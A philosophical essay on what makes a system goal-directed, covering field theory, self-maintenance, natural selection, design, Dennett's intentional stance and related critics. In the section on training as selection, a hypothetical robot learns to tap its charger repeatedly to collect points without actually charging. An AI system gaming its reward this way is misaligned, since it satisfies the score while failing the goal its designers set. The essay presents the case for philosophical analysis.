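Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, ask how persistent and plastic systems manage to behave as they do, rather than trying to define goal-directedness by necessary and sufficient conditions. They answer that an external field directs the system. This field can be any larger physical structure that surrounds it. If a current drags a torpedo off course, the torpedo can still steer by the sound of the target ship, because the sound fills the water around it wherever it drifts. The torpedo's electronics are essential, but they contain no information about where the ship is until the sound reaches them. By contrast, one billiard ball can redirect another in a collision, but it acts at a single place and cannot bring the other ball back after a disturbance.

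Fields in this sense can be unlike the ones in physics textbooks. The wall of a balloon, for example, is a field for the gas molecules inside it. Babcock and McShea also discuss caribou in Arctic Alaska, which move towards places with fewer mosquitoes. At their summer peak, the mosquitoes there weigh about 96 million pounds in total and can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from one caribou. The whole mosquito population acts on the herd as a chemical gradient acts on a cell, though no single insect directs the herd.

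Whether something is a field depends on what we compare it with. A cell is a field for the molecules inside it, but part of the mechanism of the tissue it belongs to. Being a field is therefore a relation, like being north of something, and not a matter of opinion. Researchers can also measure many fields or block them, as they did when they hid the Milky Way from dung beetles.

Babcock and McShea argue mainly from engineering. If genes alone directed the growth of an embryo, every cell would need exact instructions about when to change and where to move, and a single error would lead to many more. Chemical gradients across the embryo make correction possible. They also cite the biologist Michael Levin's work on flatworms. After electrical manipulation, a worm that has lost its head and tail can grow a head at each end, and it does so again after later cuts, although its genes have not changed.

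These are good reasons to think that fields matter, but weaker reasons to think that only the field directs, because the field often doesn't determine the goal. The air around a thermostat's sensor determines the sensor's temperature, but the dial sets the target of 20 °C. Two turtles from different beaches can swim through the same magnetic field towards different places, so the difference must come from something in the turtles. Babcock and McShea consider an organism that moves towards light at one stage of its life and away from it at another because a gene has switched. They reply that there are two goal-directed systems: the organism, which the light directs, and the gene switch, which a field inside the organism probably directs. That may be true, but then the light alone does not determine which way the organism moves.

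Some machines also recover from disturbances without any outside signal. A missile with inertial guidance measures its own accelerations and rotations, calculates its position, and corrects its course after a gust of wind. Babcock and McShea accept that such alternatives are possible but consider them fragile. Their concern is partly justified, because small errors in inertial guidance add up over time, and navigators correct them with outside signals when they can. But inertial guidance works well enough to show that persistence does not always need a field to guide the system to its target.

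The knight is a further difficulty, because the Grail does not exist and so has no field around it. Babcock and McShea would turn to his intentions. They argue that an intention surrounds conscious thought and directs it, much as an electric field directs a charged particle. Someone who wants bread may think about car keys or talk to a friend for 20 minutes, but the intention keeps bringing their thoughts back to bread. Babcock and McShea base this picture partly on Hume and partly on how wanting feels, and admit that neuroscientists know little about the physical structures involved. Even if they are right, we would still have to explain what makes the Grail the object of the knight's intention, and that seems to require a representation.

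### Evolution as a goal-directed process

Babcock and McShea also apply field theory to evolution. They treat the surroundings of a species, such as its food, predators and climate, as an ecological field that directs the species over many generations. For example, birds called white-throated rails from Madagascar settled on the island of Aldabra, which probably had no predators, and their descendants lost the ability to fly. The sea then covered the island and the flightless birds died out. After the island re-emerged, rails from Madagascar settled there again, and their descendants also became flightless. Under field theory, this is plasticity in a lineage, because the same kind of environment led to the same outcome twice.

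Under field theory, most of the large-scale evolutionary trends that biologists have proposed count as goal-directed, if they really occurred. Biology teachers often warn students that evolution is not goal-directed, but they mean that no intention or foresight guides it, and field theory doesn't imply otherwise. A run of changes in one direction that happens by chance does not count, and neither does a trend that mathematics alone explains. For example, an organism cannot have fewer than one type of cell, so lineages that begin with one type can only stay the same or gain more.

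Field theory more readily counts trends that begin at a physical limit as goal-directed. Suppose the first birds were about as small as a bird can be. As new species appeared, the average size would rise even if large birds had no general advantage, because new species could be larger but not much smaller. Field theory counts this trend as goal-directed because the limit is physical. That seems doubtful, because although the limit gives the trend a direction, a group of birds that started out much larger would not tend towards the same average size.

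### Facts, or a line on a scale?

People who disagree about whether the marble has a minimal goal may still agree about everything it does, including that it recovers from nudges, that it needs no energy to stay at the bottom and that its position determines the force on it. Babcock and McShea accept a continuous scale with the marble near the low end, while Nagel wanted a boundary somewhere above the marble. Further experiments on the marble will not show which view is right. The disagreement resembles the one in 2006 over whether Pluto was a planet, when astronomers agreed on its size and orbit.

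Other disagreements are about facts. We could find out whether the cat would leave the mousehole for a bird, whether natural selection or chance made the rails flightless, and how well a machine can hold its course without outside signals. It is harder to say what evidence could show that a system has an irreducible power beyond the mechanism that produces its behaviour.

There may also be more than one scale of goal-directedness. The marble reaches its end state far more reliably than a bacterium reaches food, but the bacterium uses energy and has a separate mechanism for changing direction. Two people could agree on all these measurements and still rank the systems differently because they weight the measurements differently. Some dividing lines still suit a given purpose better than others. An engineer has good reason to distinguish the thermostat from the marble, because she can give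 the thermostat a new target by turning a dial, but has to move or reshape the bowl to change where the marble ends up. She draws the line there because of her purpose, but whether a device has such a dial doesn't depend on her.

Some will deny that the marble belongs on the scale. Bedau diagnoses the equilibrium problem in terms of value. If having a goal requires that some outcome be good for the system, the marble has no goal, however reliably it returns to the bottom of the bowl, because nothing is good or bad for a marble. The thermostat may have no goal either, since a cold room does it no harm.

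## Goals grounded in self-maintenance, evolution or design

We can restate Bedau's objection in terms of failure. A woodpecker that drills into a tree and finds no grubs has failed, but a marble that gets stuck halfway down its bowl has only stopped. A goal seems to set a standard by which a system can succeed or fail. Philosophers call such a standard a norm, without implying any duty or conscious intention.

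Attractors alone do not provide a norm for judging whether a system has succeeded or failed. Barandiaran and Rama point out that if a goal is simply the state in which a system ends up, no system can ever fail. Every animal's main goal would then be to die. Defining failure as leaving the basin of attraction does not solve the problem, because a marble knocked out of its bowl has also left its basin, and we have no more reason to call that a failure than an escape.

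Philosophers and biologists have looked for the norm that sets a system's goals in what the system must do to go on existing, what natural selection favoured in its ancestors, and what a designer or user wanted. Whether a candle flame, a thermostat, a bacterium or a trained neural network has goals depends on which of these accounts is used. A neural network is made of many simple computing units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, until the network's outputs score well on some measure.

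### Systems that keep themselves going

On organisational accounts, norms arise in systems that would cease to exist without their own activity. A heart pumps blood to the lungs and liver, and it would soon stop if those organs failed. A heart that pumps too slowly therefore fails by a standard that comes from the body, not from a doctor. The idea is old, and according to *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), Kant thought organisms were purposive because each part is both a means and an end for the others, whereas a knife gets its purpose from its maker or user.

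In 2009, Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde drew on this tradition to define agency. Under their definition, an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate that activity according to a norm.

A candle flame is an awkward case for any account based on self-maintenance alone. Its heat melts the wax, which rises up the wick, vaporises and burns, producing more heat. The flame keeps itself going, but it does not make its own wick or look for more wax when the candle runs low. Barandiaran and Rama distinguish simple structures that depend on a flow of energy, such as whirlpools, from living things, which also produce their own parts and a boundary such as a membrane.

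A bacterium does both, and swimming towards food helps it to continue. The recordings of *E. coli* left open whether the bacteria were seeking food or MeAsp. They cannot metabolise MeAsp, so it contributes nothing to their upkeep. On an organisational account, they were therefore seeking food and swam towards MeAsp by mistake.

Thermostats and neural networks do not maintain themselves. A thermostat stays on the wall whether the room is warm or cold, and a network's weights stay on a disk whether its answers are right or wrong. Engineers may delete a network that performs badly, so its survival can depend on its performance, but only through their decision. A pet's survival may depend on its owner's decisions too, but the pet still digests its food and heals its own wounds.

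Much of what animals do has no obvious bearing on survival, so Barandiaran and Rama extend the account from bodies to habits. Repeating a habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that support it, much as a river deepens its own bed. When many habits depend on one another, the whole network needs certain conditions in order to continue, as a body does, and an action can support or disrupt it. For behaviour to be goal-directed in this setting, they require three things:

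- **Initiation.** The goal begins to shape the behaviour. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note on a walk was not walking in order to find it, but does bend down in order to pick it up.
- **Modulatory execution.** The agent adjusts to disturbances and obstacles, which is roughly what other authors call persistence and plasticity.
- **Termination.** After success, the agent moves on. After failure, it tries again in a way that takes the failure into account, or gives up and turns to something else that fits its wider goals. A faulty washing machine that repeats the same cycle does neither.

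Barandiaran and Rama apply these requirements to a well-known mistake by infants. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it each time. The experimenter then hides the toy in place B while the infant watches, but a few seconds later the infant reaches for A again. They attribute this mistake to a conflict between the habit of reaching for A and a short-term memory of the toy at B.

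Immediately after searching wrongly at A, infants look more at the people around them, which suggests that they expected to find the toy, and after several more trials they search at B. This is evidence against the interpretation that the infant wanted to reach A and succeeded. Barandiaran and Rama found little research on what infants do immediately after failing, before the experimenter starts a new trial. This gap is significant because their termination requirement concerns exactly that behaviour.

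An artificial agent could appear to an outside observer to meet all three requirements. Barandiaran and Rama would not consider that enough, because a robot that stops when its task is complete may simply be following instructions, and its failures usually have no consequences for it. Their account therefore depends mostly on self-maintenance, and the three requirements mainly show how self-maintenance appears in behaviour.

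### What natural selection favoured

Some behaviour shortens an animal's life. *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025) describes how males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia, liver damage and gut bleeding, and die soon afterwards. Males that researchers kept away from females lived longer. Self-maintenance does not explain why this mating should count as success. On an evolutionary account, it counts as success if males that behave this way tend to leave more offspring than males that don't.

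The best-known evolutionary account defines a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it in earlier generations. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped animals' ancestors survive and reproduce. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has that function, because earlier hearts were selected for pumping.

Evolutionary history can also show that an animal has made a mistake. DiFrisco and Gawne mention insects that lay their eggs on glass panes and car bonnets, apparently taking them for water. The bacteria make a similar mistake, because MeAsp closely resembles aspartate, an amino acid that *E. coli* can use. A flame has no goal on this account because, although one flame can light another, flames do not inherit differences that help some lines of flame outlast others.

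Observers can be wrong about what natural selection favoured, so goals based on selection do not depend on observers. However, two systems with the same present structure may then have different goals. A bacterium that formed by chance a moment ago would swim up the same gradients as an evolved one, for the same chemical reasons, but it would have no function given by natural selection. Barandiaran and Rama avoid this result by basing norms on how a system is organised now.

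### What a designer or user wanted

A thermostat that never turns the heater off has malfunctioned, because its makers built it to turn the heater off at the temperature on the dial. This standard depends on the makers' intentions, not the observer's, so an observer can be wrong about it, just as an archaeologist can be wrong about what an ancient tool was for.

Having a purpose in this sense is not enough for goal-directedness. A knife is for cutting but pursues no goal, and a broken thermostat can gain a new purpose as a paperweight without any change in its behaviour. The designer's intentions determine what a thermostat is for, but its wiring makes it tend to achieve that purpose. If an installer wired a thermostat backwards, it would still be for keeping the room at 20 °C, but it would push the room away from that temperature.

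Nahas argues that the functions of artefacts presuppose agents, so we cannot explain the purposes of organisms by comparing them with machines. The argument is persuasive for functions such as cutting but less so for feedback, because a machine that came together by accident could still correct its own course.

### Mistakes as evidence

*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that biologists should describe goal-directedness before they try to explain it. Defining it as the result of a genetic program rules out in advance cases that biologists ought to investigate, such as birdsong that is learned rather than inherited. Hill and colleagues also distinguish being goal-directed from having a goal, since a process may be directed without anything like a desire behind it. They propose that the mark of goal-directed activity is that it can go wrong. An action can be too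 early or too late, too weak or too strong, or directed at the wrong object.

Hill and colleagues use blood clotting as their main example. When an injury breaks a blood vessel, it exposes a protein called collagen. Platelets, the cell fragments that help form a clot, have a receptor for a short sequence of amino acids that repeats along the collagen. They respond to this sign of injury, which Hill and colleagues call a marker, rather than to the injury itself. A fatty deposit in an artery can expose the same sequence without an injury, and the resulting clot may block the artery.

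Markers can also stop an activity. A full stomach is one of the markers that end a meal. Nutrients take hours to reach the body's tissues, so an animal that kept eating until they arrived would eat far too much.

Hill and colleagues use markers to answer an objection to Nagel. In an autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells in its usual way, so Nagel's account seems to imply that its goal is to destroy those cells. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infections. The attack is misdirected because the immune system cannot distinguish certain molecules on body cells from markers of infection.

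This reply assumes that we already know the goal. The platelets respond to the same sequence in both cases, and Hill and colleagues accept that a purely physical description of markers does not separate correct responses from mistaken ones. They call the clot on the fatty deposit a mistake because they start from survival goals they expect everyone to accept. We can therefore use mistakes to detect goal-directedness without knowing its mechanism, but only if we already have some idea of the goal.

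We need to assume less when a system changes its behaviour after a mistake. The worm *C. elegans* eats bacteria, and some harmful bacteria smell like its food. The smell attracts the worms at first, but hermaphrodites learn to avoid it after experience with the harmful bacteria. This would be hard to explain if they had been seeking the smell for its own sake. The bacteria are the same as before, so the change also counts against the view that an external field alone directs the worm.

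Markers also separate the flame from the other three examples. A flame depends on wax and oxygen themselves, not on signs of them, so it can't respond to a false sign. A thermostat can respond to a false sign if there is a candle under its sensor, and a neural network that classifies images may label a husky as a wolf because there is snow in the picture. Hill and colleagues define markers only for living things, but these two cases have the same structure, except that the response is a mistake by a standard people set, not by its effect on the machine's own survival.

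### Whether goals explain anything

Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the goal-directedness of living things is not very controversial in biology, and that Mayr and the molecular biologist Jacques Monod both acknowledged it. Whether goals explain anything is much more controversial. Some biologists and philosophers hold that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither its mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. DiFrisco and Gawne argue against this view, saying that goal-directed behaviour is something for biologists to explain, and that natural selection and feedback mechanisms explain it.

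DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that many attributions of goals are circular. We might say that a stem cell develops into a specialised cell because that is its goal. But if it had died instead, we could have said that its goal was to die. Such an explanation is empty unless we can identify the goal independently of what the cell ends up doing. They doubt that anyone can do this without appealing to natural selection, except in animals that represent their goals mentally.

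The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who infers goals from outcomes alone, but something that needs an explanation can also provide one. A locksmith's work explains the shape of a key, and the shape explains why the key opens a door. Natural selection may explain why bacteria seek food, while their seeking food explains why they gather around a drop of nutrient. DiFrisco and Gawne could correctly reply that the swimming mechanism explains the gathering without mentioning goals, but that explanation is much longer. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, note that explanations in terms of goals can be briefer, need less computation and suggest hypotheses about how something works. Goals can be useful in this way without being extra causes alongside the mechanism.

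### Training as selection or design

DiFrisco and Gawne recognise two kinds of goal-directedness, one that natural selection explains and one that consists in representing goals. A trained neural network fits neither easily, because natural selection did not shape it and it is unclear whether it represents goals.

Training resembles natural selection in that nobody writes the network's inner workings. Changes that improve the score accumulate, whatever they do inside the network. But natural selection needs a population whose members reproduce at different rates, while the usual training method, gradient descent, works on a single network and calculates for each weight whether a small increase or decrease would improve the score. Engineers also choose the score and the examples, whereas natural selection has no stated target. In this respect training is closer to the breeding of sheepdogs,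 in which a shepherd decides which dogs will have puppies but does not design their brains.

Suppose engineers want a robot to recharge its battery, and train its network by giving it a point each time the robot touches the charger. During training the charger always stands under a lamp, and the network learns to steer towards light. If someone then moves the lamp, the robot goes to the lamp instead of the charger. This is a mistake by the engineers' standard. It is also a mistake if we treat training as a kind of selection, because steering towards light earned points only when it led to the charger. The insects on the car bonnet make the same kind of mistake.

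Suppose the robot learns to tap the charger repeatedly without staying long enough to charge. It fails by the engineers' standard, but tapping is what earned points in training. The standard set by training can therefore differ from what the engineers wanted, even though they chose how to award the points.

*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023) suggests another way to decide whether an ability belongs to a system or only to its design. The ability can belong to the system if it draws on knowledge the system gained from experience, through changes in how its parts are related, and if those changes do not presuppose a reward function for the whole system. Training changes the relations between a neural network's units, but it normally relies on a score for the network's overall output, so a trained network meets only part of this condition.

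### Goals that someone else set

*A Matter of Time* takes a more restrictive view, describing goal-directedness as maintenance that favours the system's own viability. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, but their norms have different origins. We lose this distinction if we attribute agency wherever an observer can pick out a preferred state. A cell's norms come from its own activity, which continually renews the structures it depends on. By this standard, an ordinary trained network has no goals of its own, because its outputs do not renew its weights or hardware. Other machines could still have goals of their own, because the paper treats an internal source of purpose as one sign among several, not as a test that separates every organism from every possible machine.

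The recharging robot comes slightly closer to the standard, since it stops moving if it fails to recharge. But its parts remain intact, and someone can charge it a year later, whereas a starved animal's body breaks down. Some software may come closer still. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* describes a search for patterns that maintain themselves in cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple local rules. Such a pattern can break up and disappear, so its activity affects whether it continues. However, the computer keeps the grid running whatever the pattern does. Anyone who thinks self-maintenance requires a system to obtain its own energy and materials will say the pattern only simulates it.

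One reply to the restrictive view is that a goal can be real even if the system did not set it. Breeders gave sheepdogs their tendency to herd, but the dogs still try to keep the flock together. Similarly, people did not choose to be hungry. A defender of the restrictive view could answer that dogs and people maintain themselves, so the goals they received have become part of a life that can go well or badly for them.

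A homing torpedo does not maintain itself, so missing the ship isn't bad for it. It has still missed, though, and may turn back towards the ship. The crew have the same reason to evade it whoever chose the target, even if the navy that launched it no longer exists. Barandiaran and Rama accept that artefacts may be goal-directed towards ends that other people define, and deny only that such artefacts are "genuinely teleological". Self-maintenance may well explain how an outcome can be good or bad for a system, which matters if we want to know whether a trained network could be harmed. But we can predict where the network will steer a robot without knowing whether arriving there would be good for the network.

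## Dennett's view: a goal is real where attributing it predicts

According to Daniel Dennett, whether a system has a goal depends only on whether we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it has one. The system does not have to maintain itself or have a history of natural selection, although either may help explain why the prediction works.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. He describes three methods, which he calls stances.

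A player who takes the *physical stance* works out the machine's move from the laws of physics and the exact state of the machine. She traces the electrical energy through every circuit until the machine prints its reply. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables for anyone to track. People take the physical stance towards a computer mainly when something is wrong with it, such as a missing power cable.

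A player who takes the *design stance* predicts the machine's move from how the machine is supposed to work, ignoring what it is made of. With a copy of the program, she can follow the instructions herself and arrive at the same move. She can choose how much detail to include, from single transistors up to the part of the program that generates strategies. Her prediction fails if something in the machine breaks.

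A player who takes the *intentional stance* treats the machine as a rational agent. The player asks what information it has about the game, assumes that it wants to win, and works out its best move. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett gives the example of a computer that will not take your knight because it knows that it would then lose a rook, and it does not want that. Such a prediction fails if the machine breaks or its program plays badly. It also seldom identifies a single move, but it may leave only half a dozen worth considering. "Intentional" here is the philosophers' word for states that are about something, as a belief can be about a rook, and does not mean "deliberate".

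In 1971, Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent had to predict their moves by asking what a good player would do.

The stance limits what we may attribute. We start with the beliefs the system ought to have, given what it has been able to perceive and what matters to it. We also start with the desires it ought to have, such as an animal's desire to survive. We have to attribute beliefs and desires together, because an action reveals a desire only if we assume certain beliefs, and reveals a belief only if we assume certain desires.

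### What the Martians miss

In 1971 Dennett set aside whether a chess-playing computer really has beliefs and desires, and said only that we can predict its moves by attributing them to it. By 1981 he was making the stronger claim that any system we can predict reliably and in many respects from the intentional stance is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

By this test, too many things seem to have goals. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett excludes the lectern because the attribution tells us nothing we did not already know. But observers differ in what they already know. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked him to imagine Martians so clever that they can predict human beings by physics alone, as an engineer predicts a thermostat. If the Martians don't need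 the intentional stance, people would seem to have beliefs only to less intelligent observers.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They might predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords, and still not see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. He could have dialled with his other hand or phrased the order differently, or a colleague could have placed it. These would all be orders for 500 shares, even though they have no particular finger movement in common.

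The Martians could calculate the alternatives too, but they would then have a list of separate results, and no reason to expect the same result from the next variation until they had calculated it. To have such a reason, they would need to group the movements by what the broker was trying to do. The thought experiment therefore shows that the Martians can overlook a pattern even if all their predictions are correct.

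### Real patterns

Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gave a more exact account of what makes a pattern real. He considers a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, each black or white. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If every row alternates ten black dots with ten white dots, one short sentence can replace the list of dots. If some dots break the pattern, the sender can add them as exceptions.

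If nine of the dots are wrong, identifying them takes 90 bits, because ten bits are enough to identify any dot, and the whole message is still much shorter than the list. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, identifying all 225 at ten bits each would take 2,250 bits, but an efficient code could reduce that to about 730. If half the dots are wrong at random, the stripes are gone and no code will be shorter than the list on average.

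According to Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone can find that description. Observers' abilities affect only which patterns they notice. People would probably miss the stripes in a picture if they saw it printed as a string of digits, and creatures with other senses might notice patterns that people cannot.

A short description may fit past events by coincidence. McAllister reports that Dennett also required projectability, meaning that the pattern continues to hold in new cases. Dennett argues that people who bet on a real pattern do better than chance, whereas astrologers have made money only by selling their patterns to others.

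Dennett returns to chess with the Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off, and one simple rule determines its next state from the present states of the cell and its eight neighbours. In principle, someone could build a computer out of patterns in this grid, using perhaps ten trillion cells, and program it to play chess. An observer would know all the physics of this world, but she could still save an enormous amount of work by looking for White's best move instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

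### The argument

Dennett's argument has four premises:

1. We can reliably predict some systems by assuming that they are rational agents with beliefs and desires.
2. We could not do this unless there were a pattern in their behaviour, because nobody can predict purely random events.
3. The pattern is real, because a description in terms of beliefs and desires is much shorter than a full list of the system's movements.
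4. Having beliefs and desires consists in nothing more than showing such a pattern.

Dennett's view implies that a system really has goals if attributing them predicts its behaviour, and that it would have them even if nobody were watching. He says we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter.

There is good evidence that human behaviour contains such a pattern, but a critic can accept this and still deny that having a goal consists in nothing more. A short description alone is also too weak a test, because "the marble settles at the bottom" is short too. To support a goal, an attribution should shorten the description of the behaviour more than any equally simple alternative that leaves goals out. This test also excludes the lectern without appealing to what anyone already knows, since "it stays where it is" is shorter than any story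 about its beliefs.

### Wanting and behaving as if one wanted

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle distinguished three ways of talking about mental states. "I am thirsty" describes *intrinsic* intentionality, a state the person really has, whatever others think. "In French, *j'ai soif* means 'I am thirsty'" describes *derived* intentionality, because the French words are about thirst only through the way people use them. "My lawn is thirsty" says only that the lawn behaves *as if* it wanted water, and describes no intentionality. Searle warned that if we give up the distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality, everything turns out to have a mind, since even water running downhill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest route.

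The warning about water is not very strong, because we can predict the water's route from gravity and the shape of the hill without any mention of wanting. Dennett also rejects the distinction between things that really have beliefs and things we merely find it useful to treat that way. He thinks we can draw it only by decree. Elsewhere he argued that human purposes are themselves derived, because natural selection gave them to us.

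Okasha points out that if one animal really has intentions and another behaves exactly as if it did, no experiment could tell them apart. That makes the distinction useless for research on animals, but it does not prove Searle wrong, since there may be facts that no experiment can reveal.

Searle's objection is strongest where wanting involves a feeling. Thirst is an unpleasant sensation as well as a tendency to look for water, and successful predictions of behaviour are poor evidence of a sensation. The objection is weaker against the claim that a system's behaviour is organised towards an outcome, since a homing torpedo turns towards the ship whether or not it feels anything.

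### Thermostats as believers

Critics also complain that Dennett's view gives beliefs to thermostats. He more or less accepts this, and is willing to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But he points out that the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. If an engineer connected the same control device to other equipment, it would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are about a room only because of what it is connected to.

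He then imagines giving the device an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear, and enough knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to a different job without changing its insides, so its states are more definitely about this room and its temperature. Dennett doesn't think real beliefs suddenly begin at any point in this series.

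The example also shows that a behavioural test can imply a lot about what is inside a system. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, an AI safety post that favours the intentional stance, denies that the stance is a form of behaviourism. It says that we probably have to know how a system is built to find out what it will do.

Saying that a thermostat has a goal is less absurd than saying it has beliefs, but it saves us little work. "It wants the room to be at 20 °C" is about as long as "it turns the heater on when its sensor is below 20 °C, and off otherwise". The second statement is also more accurate, since it correctly predicts that the heater will stay off in a cold room if someone holds a candle under the sensor. By the standard of short descriptions, then, the thermostat is at best a marginal case. An engineer and a passer-by would reach the same result if they compared the two statements.

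### Rival attributions

Two different attributions may predict equally well. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who have different theories of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. Suppose both make the same 100 predictions, each with two possible outcomes. They agree and are right 85 times, and agree and are wrong 5 times. In the other 10 cases they disagree, and each is right in 5. Each is therefore right 90 times. If there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can use the disagreements to improve his theory.

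Brown and Jones can disagree about serious matters, such as whether Ella will kill herself. If Jones predicts that she won't and she does, he can count it as one of the errors he expected, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. A closer look at her brain might have revealed what she was about to do, but that would have meant abandoning the intentional stance for a more detailed method.

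Dennett concludes that there may be no further fact about which theory describes Ella's real beliefs. Both patterns are real, and the observer chooses between them on practical grounds. He does not think this makes beliefs subjective, because the observer does not decide how well each theory predicts. A theory can still be wrong, as when defending it takes ever more far-fetched excuses for its errors.

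With this concession, Dennett can still say that Ella has goals whoever is watching, but he can't always say that she has one particular set of them. He thought that radically different theories of the same person would hardly ever work equally well, for the same reason that a long coded message is unlikely to have two unrelated solutions. Rival theories are harder to rule out for simple systems. The recordings of *E. coli* fitted the goal of finding food and the goal of finding MeAsp equally well, and bacteria do too few things for further predictions to narrow the choice much.

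### Beliefs and goals from physical assumptions

Dennett defines the intentional stance in terms of beliefs and desires, then explains having beliefs in terms of the stance. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, object that this is circular. They also object to Dennett's Martian example, arguing that a Martian who can only calculate forwards, one moment at a time, would be just as puzzled by a person who glances at a slope and predicts that a rolling rock will cross a line halfway down. The person has noticed that the rock can reach the bottom in more than one way, but the rock is not trying to get there.

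They start instead with a scientist who understands physics but has no concept of beliefs or goals. She studies an unfamiliar blob 1 cm across. In each trial, a machine releases a ball at the top of a rugged surface, and within five seconds the ball drops from one of two chutes 10 cm apart. In more than 90 per cent of trials, the blob ends up directly under the correct chute within the same five seconds. The scientist knows where the blob starts and finishes and how fast it can go, but not its path.

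She can still predict roughly where it will be after three seconds. Suppose a line on the floor runs halfway between the chutes, and the blob's top speed is 2 cm per second. The chute is 5 cm from the line, and the blob can cover at most 4 cm in the last two seconds, so it must already be on the correct side after three seconds. The scientist expects the later event from past trials, so she can infer the earlier one from it without assuming backward causation.

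The reasoning also works when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that in 50 of 100 trials the machine releases the ball with settings that normally send it left. Across all 100 trials, the ball takes an unexpected route once and the blob goes to the wrong chute 10 times. Even if all 11 failures occurred in those 50 trials, the blob must have gone left in at least 39 of them, or 78 per cent.

In principle, the scientist could predict where the blob will go from the ball's release settings alone. But the surface is so rugged that the settings that send the ball to the left chute form a long list with no obvious order. The rule that the blob goes where the ball comes out is much simpler.

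So far, the blob has something like a goal but nothing like a belief, and it might simply be drawn to the ball as if by a magnet. McGregor and Chrisley therefore put the surface in a box that closes soon after the ball's release. The scientist turns on a magnetic field inside the box, which diverts the ball from chute 1 to chute 2. If no influence from the closed box can reach the blob, it must move as it would have without the field. She can therefore imagine a world where nobody had turned on the field, ask what the blob would do there, and predict that it will go to chute 1 and miss the ball. The imaginary world plays the part of a false belief, and being under the ball plays the part of a goal.

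McGregor and Chrisley argue that explanations of this kind are justified when three conditions hold:

- The system tends to bring about a certain outcome.
- The most practical way to predict what it does in the meantime is to reason from the starting conditions and the outcome together.
- Something can happen that would prevent the outcome but cannot affect the system's behaviour beforehand.

They don't claim that every such explanation needs these conditions, and they take no position on whether the blob itself has beliefs or goals. They also recognise that the second condition depends on the scientist. If she could see a simple order in the release settings, she would not need to mention the outcome.

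The conditions still seem too easy to meet. Suppose a rock rolls down a rugged slope and nearly always hits a fence at the bottom. We can most easily predict that it will cross the halfway line by reasoning from where it ends up. If someone removes the fence while the rock is rolling, the rock keeps rolling as if the fence were still there. The rock meets all three conditions, so it too would have something like a false belief. But if the fence had stood somewhere else from the start, the rock would have rolled the same way, whereas the blob goes wherever the ball is normally going to fall. Sommerhoff's requirement that the response and the circumstance vary together would distinguish the rock from the blob.

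### Three kinds of goal attribution in biology

Dennett applies one test to every system, whereas Okasha thinks biologists attribute goals in three different contexts, and he reaches a different verdict on each.

The oldest debate is about the apparent purpose in what organisms do, as when a tadpole develops into a frog, a salamander regrows a limb or a salmon finds its home stream. Okasha doubts that these processes share one objective property. Understanding how one works does not help us understand the others, and psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none. Perhaps the processes are alike only in reminding us of someone pursuing an aim. Okasha would accept goal-directedness as a fact here if each process depended on an inner state, conscious or not, that represented its endpoint. It is unclear whether development meets this condition,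 because a tadpole's genes would have to represent the adult frog. If the processes don't meet it, he concludes, we are projecting goals onto them.

Okasha tentatively concludes that some animals do have the mentally represented goals that interest researchers on animal behaviour, and that attributing such goals to other animals is an anthropomorphic bias. If inner representations cause much of what humans do, our shared ancestry and similar nervous systems give us reason to expect the same in some other species. Scrub jays, for example, put off hiding food while other birds are watching. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test in which a rat learns to press a lever for a reward and experimenters then make the reward unattractive. If the rat still presses the lever, it is acting from habit.

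*Portia* spiders appear to survey the ground before making long detours towards their prey, even losing sight of it on the way. Experiments showed that they were following a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision. Someone who credited the spider with a plan would still have predicted many of its detours correctly. Dennett could answer that a planner and a line-follower should behave differently wherever the lines lead away from the prey, so attributing a plan would fail to predict the spider's behaviour there. Using his test properly therefore requires observing the animal in unusual circumstances as well as in its normal surroundings.

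In evolutionary biology, researchers often treat an organism as a rational agent to explain why a trait evolved. They may say that female rats kill malformed offspring because they know the offspring will not survive and don't want to waste resources on them. The rat need not think any of this. Its "goal" stands for the advantage that led natural selection to favour the behaviour. Okasha considers this way of talking a valuable heuristic, although it is not literally true.

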